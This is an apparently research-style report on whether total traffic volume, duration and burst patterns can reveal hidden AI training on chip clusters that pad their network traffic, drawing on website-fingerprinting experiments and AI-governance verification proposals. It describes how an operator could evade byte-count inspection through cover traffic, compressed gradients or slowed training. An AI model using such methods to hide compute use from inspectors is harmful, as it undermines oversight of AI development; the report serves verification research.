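# Total traffic volume and duration as evidence of AI training hidden by padding

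## What are traffic padding and coarse features, and why do they matter for AI clusters?

Traffic analysis means working out what people or machines are doing from the pattern of their communications, without reading the messages. It works on encrypted traffic because encryption hides a message's contents but not its size, direction or timing. The usual countermeasure is padding, in which the sender adds meaningless bytes so that the pattern no longer reveals the activity. Researchers have studied both mostly in web browsing, where an eavesdropper wants to know which site somebody visited.

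A newer version of the problem concerns large clusters of AI chips. Some proposed international agreements would let a cluster's operator serve AI models to users but not train large new ones. An outside inspector might check the operator's declaration by counting the bytes that the chips exchange. An operator who wanted to train in secret would then have a reason to pad the traffic.

### What an observer of encrypted traffic still sees

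Data crosses a network in small chunks called packets, which are at most about 1,500 bytes on most links. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, scrambles each piece of data but adds only a small, constant amount to its length. An internet provider, or someone on the same café network, can therefore record each packet's length, direction and time. This record, which excludes the contents, is called a trace.

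A traffic trace can reveal what a conversation is about. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece while the model is still producing it, so the packets follow the rhythm of the text. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 commercial language models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on packet sizes and timings alone. They then projected the results onto traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Each of the three countermeasures they tested, including random padding, weakened the attack but did not stop it.

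The features a classifier can use from a traffic trace range from fine to coarse. *Network-Based Website Fingerprinting* (Goldberg, 2020), a survey for an internet standards group, lists features including packet size, timing, direction, the gaps between arrivals and burstiness. The length of each packet is a fine feature. Coarse features describe the whole trace: the total bytes in each direction, the duration, and the number and size of bursts. In web traffic, a burst is a run of packets in one direction between two packets in the other, while in a cluster it is a short period of heavy traffic.

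### What padding changes and what it leaves alone

The simplest padding adds bytes to real messages, which the standard encryption protocols SSH, TLS and IPsec all allow. GnuTLS, a TLS software library, lets programmers choose how much to add, though its developers warn in the manual that processing time can still leak a message's length. A more thorough method pads every packet to the network's maximum size.

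Suppose a message travels in three packets of 200, 700 and 1,500 bytes. Full padding makes all three 1,500 bytes long, so an observer learns nothing from the size of any one packet. But the observer can still count the packets and see which way they are going, and a message that needs thirty packets still produces ten times as much traffic. Dyer, Coull and colleagues (2012) used this remaining information in *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You*. From total bytes alone, they could tell with 98% accuracy which of two websites a user had visited, even against the best of nine countermeasures.

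Senders can also insert whole dummy packets, which the survey *Darknet Traffic Analysis* (2023) describes as a way to obscure the actual volume of traffic. Dummy packets that imitate a permitted activity are called cover traffic. In the extreme case, a sender could transmit bytes, real or fake, at a constant rate day and night, and an observer would see the same traffic level whatever the sender was doing. Goldberg considers that defence effective but far too expensive.

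These methods only add bytes, so padding can make a small transfer look large by using extra bandwidth, but it cannot make a large transfer look small. A sender who has a lot of real data but needs a modest total has to send less of it, or spread it over more time so that less crosses in any given hour. This limit is a nuisance for defenders on the web, but it matters far more in an AI cluster, where the forbidden activity moves more data than the permitted one.

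### Which chips have to exchange data in training and in inference

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) divides a model's life into four stages: design, when researchers experiment; training, when the model learns from a large dataset; enhancement, when developers refine it on smaller datasets; and deployment, when people use it. Running the model for users is called inference. Proposed limits mostly target the training stage, also called pre-training, which needs especially large amounts of computing power.

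To train a large model in reasonable time, developers run many copies of it in parallel. Each copy reads and predicts a different batch of text, then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the error. Each copy sends out its gradient, receives the average of all the gradients, and applies the same update as the others before starting the next batch. This exchange is called gradient synchronization, and in ordinary training it happens at every step. The gradient has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model itself. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, that is about 810 gigabytes at the usual precision.

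Inference has no such step. A copy receives tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and produces more tokens, each of which fits in about two bytes. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) points out that a copy's inputs and outputs don't depend on any other copy, so an inspector could cut each copy off from its neighbours without users noticing. Because of this difference in what has to travel, training moves far more data than inference, a gap that Sarbakysh, Moskvin and others put at several orders of magnitude.

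The contrast between training and inference holds for traffic between copies of a model, but not for traffic within one copy. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so operators spread each copy over dozens or even a few hundred chips, which exchange intermediate results constantly in both training and inference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, has served its models with groups of 4 servers to read prompts and groups of 18 to write answers. An inspector who drew a boundary around each server would see heavy traffic even between servers running only inference, so each boundary has to enclose a whole copy.

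Even then, an operator starting a serving copy for inference must first load the weights onto the chips, which moves as much data as a gradient exchange. This transfer goes in only one direction and happens rarely, which helps an inspector recognize it.

### Three places to count the bytes

Chips in a data center are grouped into pods, and very fast links join the chips within each pod. A common example is one rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. A slower network connects the pods to one another and to storage, and the building as a whole connects to the outside world. An inspector can therefore measure traffic at three boundaries.

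Links inside a pod are the least useful of these for telling training from inference, because both activities fill them with the traffic of a single copy of the model. They are also hard to reach. According to nacicankaya's April 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the newest racks run on copper, which an outsider cannot tap without help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters.

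The pod uplink is all the links that connect a pod to everything outside it. If each pod serves its own copy of a model, the uplink carries prompts, answers and little else apart from the occasional loading of weights. If many pods train one model together, it carries large volumes of gradients in both directions. Serving and training differ most in this traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a bandwidth cap here, which is an enforced upper limit on the bytes that may cross a boundary in a given time. Pods of about 128 chips would have fast links inside and very slow links outside, with enough bandwidth for tokens but too little for gradients. An inspector could also leave the links at full speed and only count the bytes that cross them.

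Traffic is easiest to measure at the external link, which connects the data center to the outside world. Only a few fibers leave the building, and nacicankaya estimates that equipment to monitor them would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. However, gradients cross this link only when a training run spans several data centers, since pods in the same building can exchange them internally. Heim and colleagues expected little traffic to outside networks during a frontier training run. A cheating operator would therefore have too little external traffic, and padding is well suited to adding more because dummy users can send dummy prompts.

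Google links more than 9,000 of its own chips, called TPUs, into a single pod, and nacicankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without crossing its uplink. Counting traffic at the uplink is therefore informative only if the inspector also limits the size of the pods or can see some of what happens inside them.

### Why an inspector would count bytes

Interest in this problem comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the concern that advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or escape human control. States might agree to hold back, but not if a rival could continue in secret and gain an advantage. The paper divides verification into confirming that declared uses of chips follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Training disguised as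 declared inference falls under the second task. The paper focuses on large operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

Scher and Thiergart examine one such rule in detail, a ban on training runs above an agreed amount of computation. The rule uses computation as a proxy for danger, which nobody can yet measure directly. Switching off the chips would be the simplest way to enforce the ban, but by then AI systems may be doing valuable or even critical work, and Scher and Thiergart want permitted uses to continue. If inference stays legal on chips that could also be used for training, someone has to tell the two apart.

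An inspector could do that by reading the code, but the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call the operator's side the "Prover" and the inspector's side the "Verifier", and each state may have to be both. They judge that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart add that a country's AI code and weights could become some of its most closely guarded secrets.

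Sarbakysh and Moskvin contrast counting bytes with network taps, which require much more access. Taps are one of six layers of checking that Baker and colleagues describe, and they capture the data itself so that someone can compare it with what the operator declared. A byte counter needs only the amount and rate of traffic, so the operator could encrypt everything that passes through it. The inspector is then in much the same position as the eavesdropper in the café, except that the inspector has agreed not to see the contents.

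Scher and Thiergart think many other outward signs, such as the power that chips draw, are easy to fake. For instance, a developer could run training 20% slower so that it resembles inference, a slowdown they think a determined state would readily accept. They consider limits on bandwidth harder to get around because training and inference differ much more in traffic. Heim and colleagues, who wanted cloud companies to classify their customers' work partly by the traffic between servers, expected that customers could alter their work to escape detection, probably losing some performance. Neither group worked out what padding in particular would achieve.

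### The question for a cluster that pads

Suppose an operator declares only inference but trains a large model as well, or instead. The inspector has a counter on every pod uplink, and we assume that the counters are accurate and that no other channel exists. Both assumptions are hard to guarantee. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivially spoofable in that form. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal cages around the pods to block hidden radio links. But an operator who can falsify the counters doesn't need padding, so tampering is best treated as a separate problem.

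A web trace begins and ends with the loading of a page, but a cluster runs continuously, so the inspector must also choose a period to measure. The total volume depends on whether that period is a minute or a month. Duration here means how long heavy traffic persists.

For the chosen period, let *A* be the largest total that the inspector would accept as inference, *R* the bytes that the hidden training run has to move across the uplinks, and *P* the padding. The counter shows *R* + *P*. If *R* is smaller than *A*, the operator can add cover traffic until the total looks like inference. If *R* is larger than *A*, padding can't help because it only adds to the total, so the operator has to reduce *R*. The operator could let the pods work alone for longer between synchronizations, as in the low-communication methods that researchers have developed for training over slow links. It could also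 compress the gradients, train a smaller model, or accept that the run will take many times longer.

A web user who wants privacy can't change the size of a page, but the operator controls both ends of every link and can redesign the training itself. This makes the operator a stronger opponent than anyone in the web experiments. But the inspector's task is simpler in one respect, because there are only two activities to tell apart, while Dyer and colleagues had to choose among as many as 775 web pages. Whether the totals still reveal training depends on how far *R* exceeds *A* in a serious training run, and on how much speed, scale or quality the operator must give up to eliminate the difference.

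## How well do total bytes, duration and bursts identify traffic that has been padded?

Most of the evidence that totals still identify traffic after padding comes from one set of experiments. In 2012 Dyer and colleagues tested nine defences against seven classifiers on the same web traffic. Earlier researchers had often tested a defence only against an attack of their own, which could make the defence look much stronger than it was. Marc Liberatore and Brian Levine, for example, reported in 2006 that padding every packet to the maximum size cut the accuracy of one of their attacks to about 7%. But that attack relied on packet lengths, which such padding hides.

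### How the experiments worked

The traffic came from two existing collections, one of 2,000 web pages recorded by Liberatore and Levine and one of 775 pages recorded three years later by Dominik Herrmann's group. For both, a computer loaded each page many times through an encrypted connection to a proxy server and saved a trace of each visit. The older collection contains many failed recordings, and 14% of its traces have ten packets or fewer, compared with 0.4% in the newer one. Dyer and colleagues found the same trends in both, so they concentrated on the newer collection. The accuracies below come from that collection, where the median visit lasted 3.6 seconds and used 256 packets and about 236,000 bytes.

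Each trial used *k* randomly chosen pages, from 2 up to all 775. The attacker knew that the user had visited one of these pages and had to work out which. For each page the researchers took 20 consecutive recordings, trained the classifier on the first 16 and tested it on the other 4. They applied the defence to all 20, so the classifier was trained on padded traffic. A defence that changes every visit to a page in the same way therefore helps only if it also makes that page resemble others. Accuracy is the share of test recordings that the classifier matched to the right page.

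Of the nine defences, two add a random amount of padding within the 255 bytes that SSH, TLS and IPsec allow, five pad packets by other rules, and two imitate the packet lengths of a different page. In this table, the range of extra bytes covers both collections, and the accuracies are for choosing among 128 pages.

| Type | Defence | Extra bytes | Accuracy from total bytes alone | Accuracy from total bytes, duration and bursts |
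|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Encryption only | 0% | 80% | 94% |
| Protocol padding | One random amount for the whole connection | 7–9% | 55% | 92% |
| Protocol padding | A new random amount for each packet | 7–9% | 77% | 94% |
| Other padding | Round up to a multiple of 128 bytes | 3–4% | 80% | 94% |
| Other padding | Round up to a power of two | 9–10% | 77% | 95% |
| Other padding | Pad to 128 bytes or to the maximum | 39–42% | 72% | 92% |
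| Other padding | Pad to the maximum | 58–81% | 63% | 88% |
| Other padding | Pad by a random amount, up to the maximum | 29–40% | 65% | 88% |
| Imitation | Direct target sampling | 67–86% | 41% | 80% |
| Imitation | Traffic morphing | 50–61% | 43% | 86% |

Adding more padding did not reliably give more protection. Against identification by total bytes, padding every packet in a connection by the same random amount (7% extra data on the newer collection) worked better than padding every packet to the maximum size (58% extra). It also worked much better than choosing a new random amount for each packet, which added the same amount of data. Dyer and colleagues explain that fresh random amounts average out over a visit, whereas a single amount shifts all the packet lengths together, probably to values that the training recordings did not include.

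### What each coarse feature reveals

Dyer and colleagues then built classifiers that ignored individual packet lengths. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates from the training recordings how often each page produces each value of a feature, then picks the page most likely to have produced a new recording. The next table shows how each classifier did against the most effective of the nine defences.

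| Information used | 2 pages | 128 pages | 775 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Duration | 82% | 9% | 3% |
| Total bytes in each direction | 98% | 41% | 18% |
| Bytes in each burst | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| All three (VNG++) | 99% | 80% | 61% |
| Packet lengths, packet order and total bytes (support vector machine) | 99% | 82% | 63% |

The classifier for total bytes used two numbers per visit, the bytes sent and the bytes received. These totals barely varied between visits to the same page but differed a lot between pages. Two pages chosen at random seldom have similar totals, so the two-page test is easy. Among hundreds of pages, many have totals close to those of other pages, so accuracy falls.

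Padding individual packets does little to hide a visit's total bytes. If each packet in a 256-packet visit gets a random amount of padding, up to 248 bytes, the total grows by about 32,000 bytes. That increase typically varies by only about 1,200 bytes, or half a percent of a median visit, because the high and low amounts mostly cancel out. Two pages whose totals differ by 50,000 bytes are still easy to tell apart. Padding every packet to the maximum size adds many more bytes but no randomness, so the total still depends on the number of packets.

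Duration was much weaker. It separated two pages fairly well, but it was right only 9% of the time with 128 candidates and 3% with 775. Even on unpadded traffic, it was right only about 10% of the time with 128 candidates, because most pages take a similar time to load. Li, Guo and Hopper (2017), in *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses*, give an example from Tor, an anonymity network that relays traffic through several computers in equal-sized pieces. Google's German home page took about 3 to 20 seconds to load and Facebook's took 5 to 20, so load time does little to show which one a user visited. Their packet counts did not overlap, with 700 to 1,000 for Google's page and 1,100 to 1,600 for Facebook's.

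Bursts add some information about the order of events. In web traffic, a burst often corresponds to one request or one object on the page, such as an image. Dyer and colleagues illustrate the counting with five packets: 100 bytes up (from the user to the server), 1,500 down, 100 down, 200 up and 300 up. The direction changes twice, so there are three bursts, of 100, 1,600 and 500 bytes. The classifier rounds each burst up to a multiple of 600 bytes, giving 600, 1,800 and 600, and uses these sizes with their directions. Rounding removes small differences between visits to the same page and some of the noise that padding adds. The method ignores the 52-byte packets that only acknowledge receipt, because they would break up the bursts.

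With burst sizes alone, the classifier still identified more than half of the visits among 775 pages, three times as many as with total bytes. Adding total bytes and duration to the burst sizes produced VNG++, which identified 61% of visits.

### Why imitating another page's packets fails

The two imitation defences go further than padding by trying to make one page look like another. Suppose a user visits page A and wants an observer to mistake it for page B. In direct target sampling, whenever A has a packet to send, the software draws a length at random from the lengths that B usually produces. If the drawn length is longer than the packet, the software pads the packet to that length. If it is shorter, the software sends only that much and draws again for the rest. Traffic morphing has the same aim but first computes how to turn A's lengths into B's while adding the fewest bytes. When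 A has no more data to send, both methods send dummy packets until the mix of lengths is close enough to B's.

An observer then sees roughly the right proportions of short and long packets. But a visit with 1,000 packets can have the same proportions as one with 100. The software usually adds no more than 10 or 12 dummy packets at the end, which hardly changes the total or the duration. The bursts also remain, because the software doesn't rearrange when each side sends.

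How well morphing hid a page depended heavily on what the attacker measured. The classifier from Herrmann's group used only the proportions of packet lengths. Among 128 pages, morphing cut its accuracy from 99% to 6%, while VNG++ still reached 86%. *k-fingerprinting* (Hayes and Danezis, 2015) also found that morphing did little against a different classifier, tested on 100 pages loaded over Tor. The classifier was right 91% of the time with no defence and 90% with morphing, even though morphing added about 50% more traffic.

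### Whether the features or the algorithm did the work

The strongest existing classifier in the 2012 tests was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates examples of two classes. Andriy Panchenko's group had published it the year before. It used individual packet lengths, their order, the total bytes and markers showing where the traffic changed direction. On unpadded traffic it scored 96% among all 775 pages, against 91% for VNG++. Against the best defence its lead shrank to two points, because once padding had blurred the packet lengths, they added very little to the coarse features.

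Dyer and colleagues tested whether the learning algorithm mattered by giving Panchenko's features to a naive Bayes classifier instead of a support vector machine. Among 128 pages, naive Bayes scored 98% on unpadded traffic and the support vector machine scored 97%. When every packet was padded to the maximum size, naive Bayes scored 92% and the support vector machine 90%. They concluded that the features mattered, not the learning algorithm.

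Their results mostly support that, with one large exception. When the defence added a single random amount for the whole connection, naive Bayes dropped to 59% while the support vector machine stayed at 91%. VNG++, which is also naive Bayes but uses only coarse features, scored 92%. Naive Bayes therefore did poorly with the fine features that the defence had shifted, but well with the coarse features that it had hardly changed.

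### Which features reveal the most

Accuracy shows how well one classifier did, and it gives only indirect evidence about how much each feature contributed. Li and colleagues measured the contribution directly, in bits. If *W* is the website and *F* is a feature, the information that the feature leaks is

*I*(*F*; *W*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *F*),

where *H*(*W*) is the observer's uncertainty about the website beforehand and *H*(*W* | *F*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the feature. With 100 equally likely websites, the uncertainty at the start is 6.64 bits, and each bit of leakage halves the number of plausible candidates.

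They applied this to 3,043 features from more than 211,000 visits over Tor. The rounded number of outgoing packets leaked the most information of any single feature, 3.45 bits, which is equivalent to narrowing 100 candidates to about 9. The number of incoming packets leaked 3.04 bits. Total duration leaked only 1.21 bits, which leaves about 43 of 100 candidates. Since Tor sends data in pieces of equal size, a packet count is practically a measurement of total volume.

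The packet counts together leaked 5.75 of the 6.64 bits available, and the burst features together leaked 6.2. Li and colleagues also found that 83 of the 183 most informative features mostly repeated information in the others, and that 33 of those 83 nearly duplicated the total packet count. Many of the elaborate features researchers have proposed are therefore indirect measurements of volume.

Hayes and Danezis instead trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and ranked features by how much each helped the trees to separate the pages. The number of incoming packets ranked first. The number of outgoing packets and the shares of incoming and outgoing packets in the total were always among the top five. Durations ranked 30th to 50th, and the gaps between packets ranked 40th to 70th. The two studies differ on whether incoming or outgoing volume matters more,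 but the difference is small, and volume ranks far above duration in both.

These rankings come from Tor, where every piece of data already has the same length. In *You get PADDING, everybody gets PADDING! You get privacy?*, Siby, Barman and colleagues (2022) studied ordinary browsing over QUIC, a newer protocol that includes a padding option. They recorded 40 visits to each of 150 pages and measured success with the F1-score, which counts both missed and mistaken identifications. Their classifier scored 95.8% without a defence and fell only to 93.9% when individual packet sizes were completely hidden. Total volume then became the most useful feature.

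The next step in their experiment shows that padding has to hide more than volume. They padded each visit's total up to the next whole megabyte. The median page downloads only about 750,000 bytes, so many pages ended up with the same total. Yet the score stayed at 92.2%, because the classifier relied instead on the order of incoming and outgoing packets. In a separate test, removing all timing information lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

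Siby and colleagues also tested the classifier on records from NetFlow, a common monitoring tool that keeps a summary of each connection, including its totals, and discards the individual packets. The classifier still scored 90.5% on these summaries, relying mostly on the total numbers of bytes and packets, so an observer who counts every packet loses little by keeping only the totals for each connection. When NetFlow sampled only one packet in ten, the score fell to 66.4%.

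### What newer classifiers add

The nine existing defences that Dyer and colleagues compared added at most 86% to the traffic, and most added much less. Later defences add dummy packets more aggressively or delay real ones, which makes whole-visit totals less useful for identifying traffic. *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2023) measured this on visits to 95 websites. Features that summarize an entire visit leaked very different amounts of information depending on the defence, but the number of packets in each second leaked almost the same amount with no defence as with two defences that insert dummy packets.

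They therefore divided each visit into 44-millisecond slots, counted the packets going each way in each slot, and trained a neural network on these counts. They say the network is robust because extra packets spread over many slots, so no single count changes much, and a packet with a short delay often still falls into the same slot. The defence Front inserts random dummy packets, mostly near the start of a visit, and roughly doubles the traffic. It reduced the accuracy of Hayes and Danezis's classifier from 94% to 53%, but that of the slot-counting network only from 99% to 93%. RegulaTor, which reshapes traffic into regular surges, reduced the network's accuracy to 67%, and a defence that sends packets at fixed rates reduced it to 9%.

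These results qualify the 2012 finding about totals. A single total for a whole visit remains reliable when padding adds modest or predictable amounts, but a series of totals over short periods is more reliable when the additions are large and random. Such a series is a finer version of the coarse features, because it still records only volume and direction, not packet lengths.

Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues had already tried an approach between the two in *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (2016). They plotted the running total of traffic during a visit and used points on the curve as features, which captures bursts and ordering without measuring them separately. In Hayes and Danezis's comparison, this was as accurate as their own method on undefended traffic. But Shen and colleagues found that it scored only 31% against Front, presumably because an early dummy packet changes every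 later value of the running total.

Packet timing also carries information that an observer would miss by recording only when a visit starts and ends. *Tik-Tok* (2019) found that most single timing features leak little, but that groups of them leak much more. *WFCAT* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) counted how often each length of gap between packets occurs, and found that timing still leaks information under strong defences.

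Neural networks have made it harder to show that a defence works, because low accuracy in an experiment may only mean that nobody has yet built the right classifier. Li and colleagues tested a defence that fills unusual gaps in the traffic with dummy packets. The four classifiers its designers had used reached at most 26% accuracy, but Li and colleagues measured a leakage of about 6.4 bits, nearly all there was to learn. A neural network later identified 90% of visits despite the defence. This also weakens the claim that the algorithm does not matter, because such a network learns its own features from the raw sequence of packets. According to *DeepSE-WF* (2023), features designed by hand are no longer a reliable way to judge defences against neural network attacks. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that designers can tune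 a defence to beat known classifiers and get a false sense of security.

### Clean recordings and a known list of pages

The high accuracies also depend on favourable conditions for the attacker. In the 2012 experiments, the attacker had a complete list of the pages the user might visit and trained on recordings made in the same way as the test recordings. Each trace contained a single page load with a clear beginning and end, and the browser never reused files saved from an earlier visit. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks could be less effective in practice, without these conditions.

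A classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on whether its training data is recent and comes from the same browser. Siby and colleagues trained a classifier in March 2021 and tested it on visits to the same sites in September, and its score fell from 95.8% to 35.2%. Training on Firefox visits and testing on Chromium visits had a similar effect. New training data restored the accuracy in both cases, so the traffic still contained identifying information, but the original examples no longer matched it.

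A known list of candidate pages matters even more. Panchenko and colleagues tested more than 300,000 web pages and found that no existing method, including their own, could reliably pick out a single page among so many. Recognizing a website from visits to any of its pages was more feasible. When most visits are to pages the observer isn't looking for, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Hayes and Danezis tried to detect 55 pages among 100,000 others. After training on 2,000 of the other pages, their classifier recognized 93% of visits to the 55 and raised a false alarm on 3.2% of the rest, but only a third of its alarms were correct. With 16,000 training pages, the false alarm rate fell to 0.3%, and 86% of the alarms were correct.

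## What does it cost to hide the totals, and does it work?

To hide total bytes, duration and bursts together, a defence has to make visits to every page look alike. After the nine defences with lower overhead had failed, Dyer and colleagues tested how much overhead this would require by designing a deliberately inefficient defence called BuFLO (Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator).

### Sending at a constant rate

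BuFLO has settings for packet size (*d* bytes), the interval between packets (*ρ* milliseconds) and the minimum length of the transmission (*τ* milliseconds). When a visit begins, each side starts sending packets at the set size and interval. Real data waits in a buffer until there is room for it in a packet. If the buffer is empty when a packet is due, the software sends a dummy of the same size. The stream stops once *τ* milliseconds have passed and no real data is left. Packet lengths, gaps and bursts are then the same for every page, so only the time when the stream stops can differ.

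Dyer and colleagues simulated eight combinations of settings on the same recordings as before, with 128 candidate pages. The table gives the accuracy of the support vector machine, which was the strongest classifier in every row but the last, where another was 0.2 points more accurate. Without a defence, the support vector machine was 97% accurate, compared with 0.8% for guessing.

| Minimum time (*τ*) | Interval (*ρ*) | Packet size (*d*) | Extra bytes | Extra delay | Accuracy |
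|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ms | 1,000 bytes | 93.5% | 6.0 s | 27.3% |
| None | 40 ms | 1,500 bytes | 120.0% | 3.6 s | 23.3% |
| None | 20 ms | 1,000 bytes | 140.5% | 2.4 s | 20.9% |
| None | 20 ms | 1,500 bytes | 201.3% | 1.2 s | 24.1% |
| 10 s | 40 ms | 1,000 bytes | 129.2% | 6.0 s | 14.1% |
| 10 s | 40 ms | 1,500 bytes | 197.5% | 3.6 s | 9.4% |
| 10 s | 20 ms | 1,000 bytes | 364.5% | 2.4 s | 7.3% |
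| 10 s | 20 ms | 1,500 bytes | 418.8% | 1.2 s | 5.1% |

The setting with the least padding nearly doubled the traffic, and the attacker still identified more than a quarter of the visits. The setting with the most padding sent more than five times the original bytes and cut the attacker's accuracy to 5.1%. Padding that made every stream last at least ten seconds protected users better than padding that only made the stream faster. With the ten-second minimum, 129% extra traffic reduced accuracy to 14.1%, while 201% extra traffic without it left accuracy at 24.1%.

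Because the rate is constant, a stream's duration determines its total bytes. BuFLO reveals both whenever a stream runs past *τ*, because the stream then ends at a time that depends on the page's size. This happens when the page is still producing data at *τ*, or when it has finished but *d* and *ρ* allow so few bytes per second that the buffer has not yet emptied.

Padding at a slow rate can even help the attacker. With 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds, each side can send only 25,000 bytes per second. If nearly all of the median visit's roughly 236,000 bytes were download, the visit would take over nine seconds instead of 3.6, and a page twice as large would take twice as long. Duration reveals little about an unpadded visit, but here it became a measure of size, and the accuracy of the time-only classifier rose from 9.9% to 27.3%.

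These simulations favored BuFLO because they assumed that computers can send packets at exact intervals, which Dyer and colleagues considered very difficult in practice, and that the software always knows when a page has started and finished loading.

### Padding to a shared total

Two pages are indistinguishable by volume only if their padded totals are the same, so the shared total has to be at least as large as the larger page. Dyer and colleagues drew the general conclusion that a defence must pad every page in a group to nearly the total of the largest one. The cost of doing so is

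extra bytes ÷ real bytes = (largest total ÷ average total) − 1.

Suppose three web pages are 1, 2 and 10 megabytes. Padding them all to 10 megabytes means sending 30 megabytes to deliver 13, which is 131% extra. Padding only the smallest page, to 2 megabytes, adds just 8%, but the observer can then always recognize the largest page and has an even chance of guessing which of the other two the user visited. If users visit all the pages equally often, the observer's average accuracy is the number of distinct sizes after padding divided by the number of pages, here two thirds.

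*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) uses this reasoning to prove a lower bound on the traffic any defence must add. It considers an observer who sees only the total bytes of each visit. A defence that limits every observer to accuracy *ε* must also limit this one, so every such defence must add at least as much traffic as it takes to defeat this observer. The paper assumes that each page has a fixed size and that the defence cannot compress or shorten it. The method that adds the least traffic is then to sort the *n* pages by size, cut the list into at most *εn* groups of consecutive pages, and pad each page to the size of the largest in its group.

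If *s*ₙ is the size of the largest of *n* pages and *C*(*k*, *n*) is the fewest bytes needed to send them in *k* groups, then

*C*(*k*, *n*) = the minimum over *j* of [*C*(*k* − 1, *n* − *j*) + *j* × *s*ₙ].

The last group contains the *j* largest pages, each padded to *s*ₙ, and the same rule applies to the remaining pages. A computer can check the possibilities quickly.

Cai and colleagues called the resulting bounds surprisingly low. Their figures for 800 popular websites imply that limiting the observer to 3.4% accuracy, or about 27 groups, requires at least 6% extra traffic, while limiting it to 0.4%, or about three groups, requires about 100%. The last reductions in accuracy require by far the most extra traffic because they force pages of very different sizes into the same group.

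### Tamaraw

A real defence uses more bandwidth than this minimum because it also has to hide the order and timing of packets, and because a page's total isn't known in advance. Cai and colleagues designed Tamaraw to get closer to the minimum. It sends 750-byte packets at fixed intervals, with a longer interval for uploads because browsers send much less than they receive. Instead of using BuFLO's minimum time, it pads the number of packets in each direction to the next multiple of a number *L*. With *L* set to 100, the padded totals go up in steps of 75,000 bytes. Two pages with the same padded totals in both directions look identical, however long they take to load.

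BuFLO and Tamaraw were tested against an ideal attacker who can tell two pages apart whenever their traffic differs at all, so the results will still hold if someone builds a better classifier. On the 800 websites, with 130% extra traffic, BuFLO left 553 distinguishable groups and Tamaraw left 18, giving the attacker average accuracies of 69% and 2.25%. BuFLO did badly because the traffic for any page that ran past the minimum time stopped when that page finished loading.

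Tamaraw still added 199% extra traffic to limit the attacker to 3.4% accuracy, which is 31 times the theoretical minimum for that accuracy. It pads to the same steps whichever pages the user might visit, so it doesn't group pages in the way that adds the least traffic. Users would also notice the delay. In a separate test on 100 websites, Tamaraw increased loading times by about 320%, roughly as much as BuFLO.

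### Grouping pages whose traffic is alike

In *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting* (2014), Wang, Cai and colleagues chose the groups according to the pages. They treated a visit over Tor as a sequence of equal-sized packets going up or down. For each group, they looked for a short common supersequence, which is a sequence that contains every page's packets in their original order. If one page produces "up, down, down, down" and another "up, down, up, down", the sequence "up, down, up, down, down" contains both, so each page can match it by adding one dummy packet.

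Finding the shortest such sequence for many pages is computationally infeasible in general, so they used an approximation. In the version they tested, the browser follows one of two supersequences and pads the visit to the next of several fixed stopping points. A page's stopping point corresponds to the shared total in the lower bound.

With about 59% extra traffic, this design guaranteed that no attacker could identify any of 100 pages more than 10% of the time. The researchers' own attack reached 6.8% accuracy. On the same pages, BuFLO needed 190% extra traffic to reduce that attack's accuracy to 10%. Tamaraw reduced it to an average of 9% with 96% extra traffic, but the attack was still right more than 20% of the time on 16 of the pages, and 60% of the time on one of them.

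The guarantee applies only to the recordings that the researchers used to design the defence, so it may not hold as web pages change. The defence also needs a database of traffic patterns and has to delay real packets, which is harder than adding dummy ones.

### When cheap padding worked better

A result in *I Know Why You Went to the Clinic* (Miller, Huang and colleagues, 2014) seems to contradict the view that packet padding achieves little. Dyer and colleagues had found that rounding each packet up to a power of two lowered the accuracy of Panchenko's support vector machine only from 97.2% to 96.6%. Miller and colleagues tested the same padding and saw the same classifier's accuracy fall from 60% to 22%.

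The two experiments tested different attacks. Dyer and colleagues' attacker had to recognize the home pages of different websites, with browser caching off and with training and test recordings from the same computer. Miller and colleagues' attacker already knew which website the user was on and had to identify the page. Miller and colleagues collected 463,125 page loads from ten websites, including hospitals, banks and Netflix, with caching on and with different computers and cookies for training and testing.

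Pages on one website share images and layout, which a browser with a cache doesn't download again. That leaves less traffic and smaller differences between pages, so a modest amount of padding can obscure those differences. Even without padding, one attack's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% when caching, cookies and browsing history differed between the attack's training and testing.

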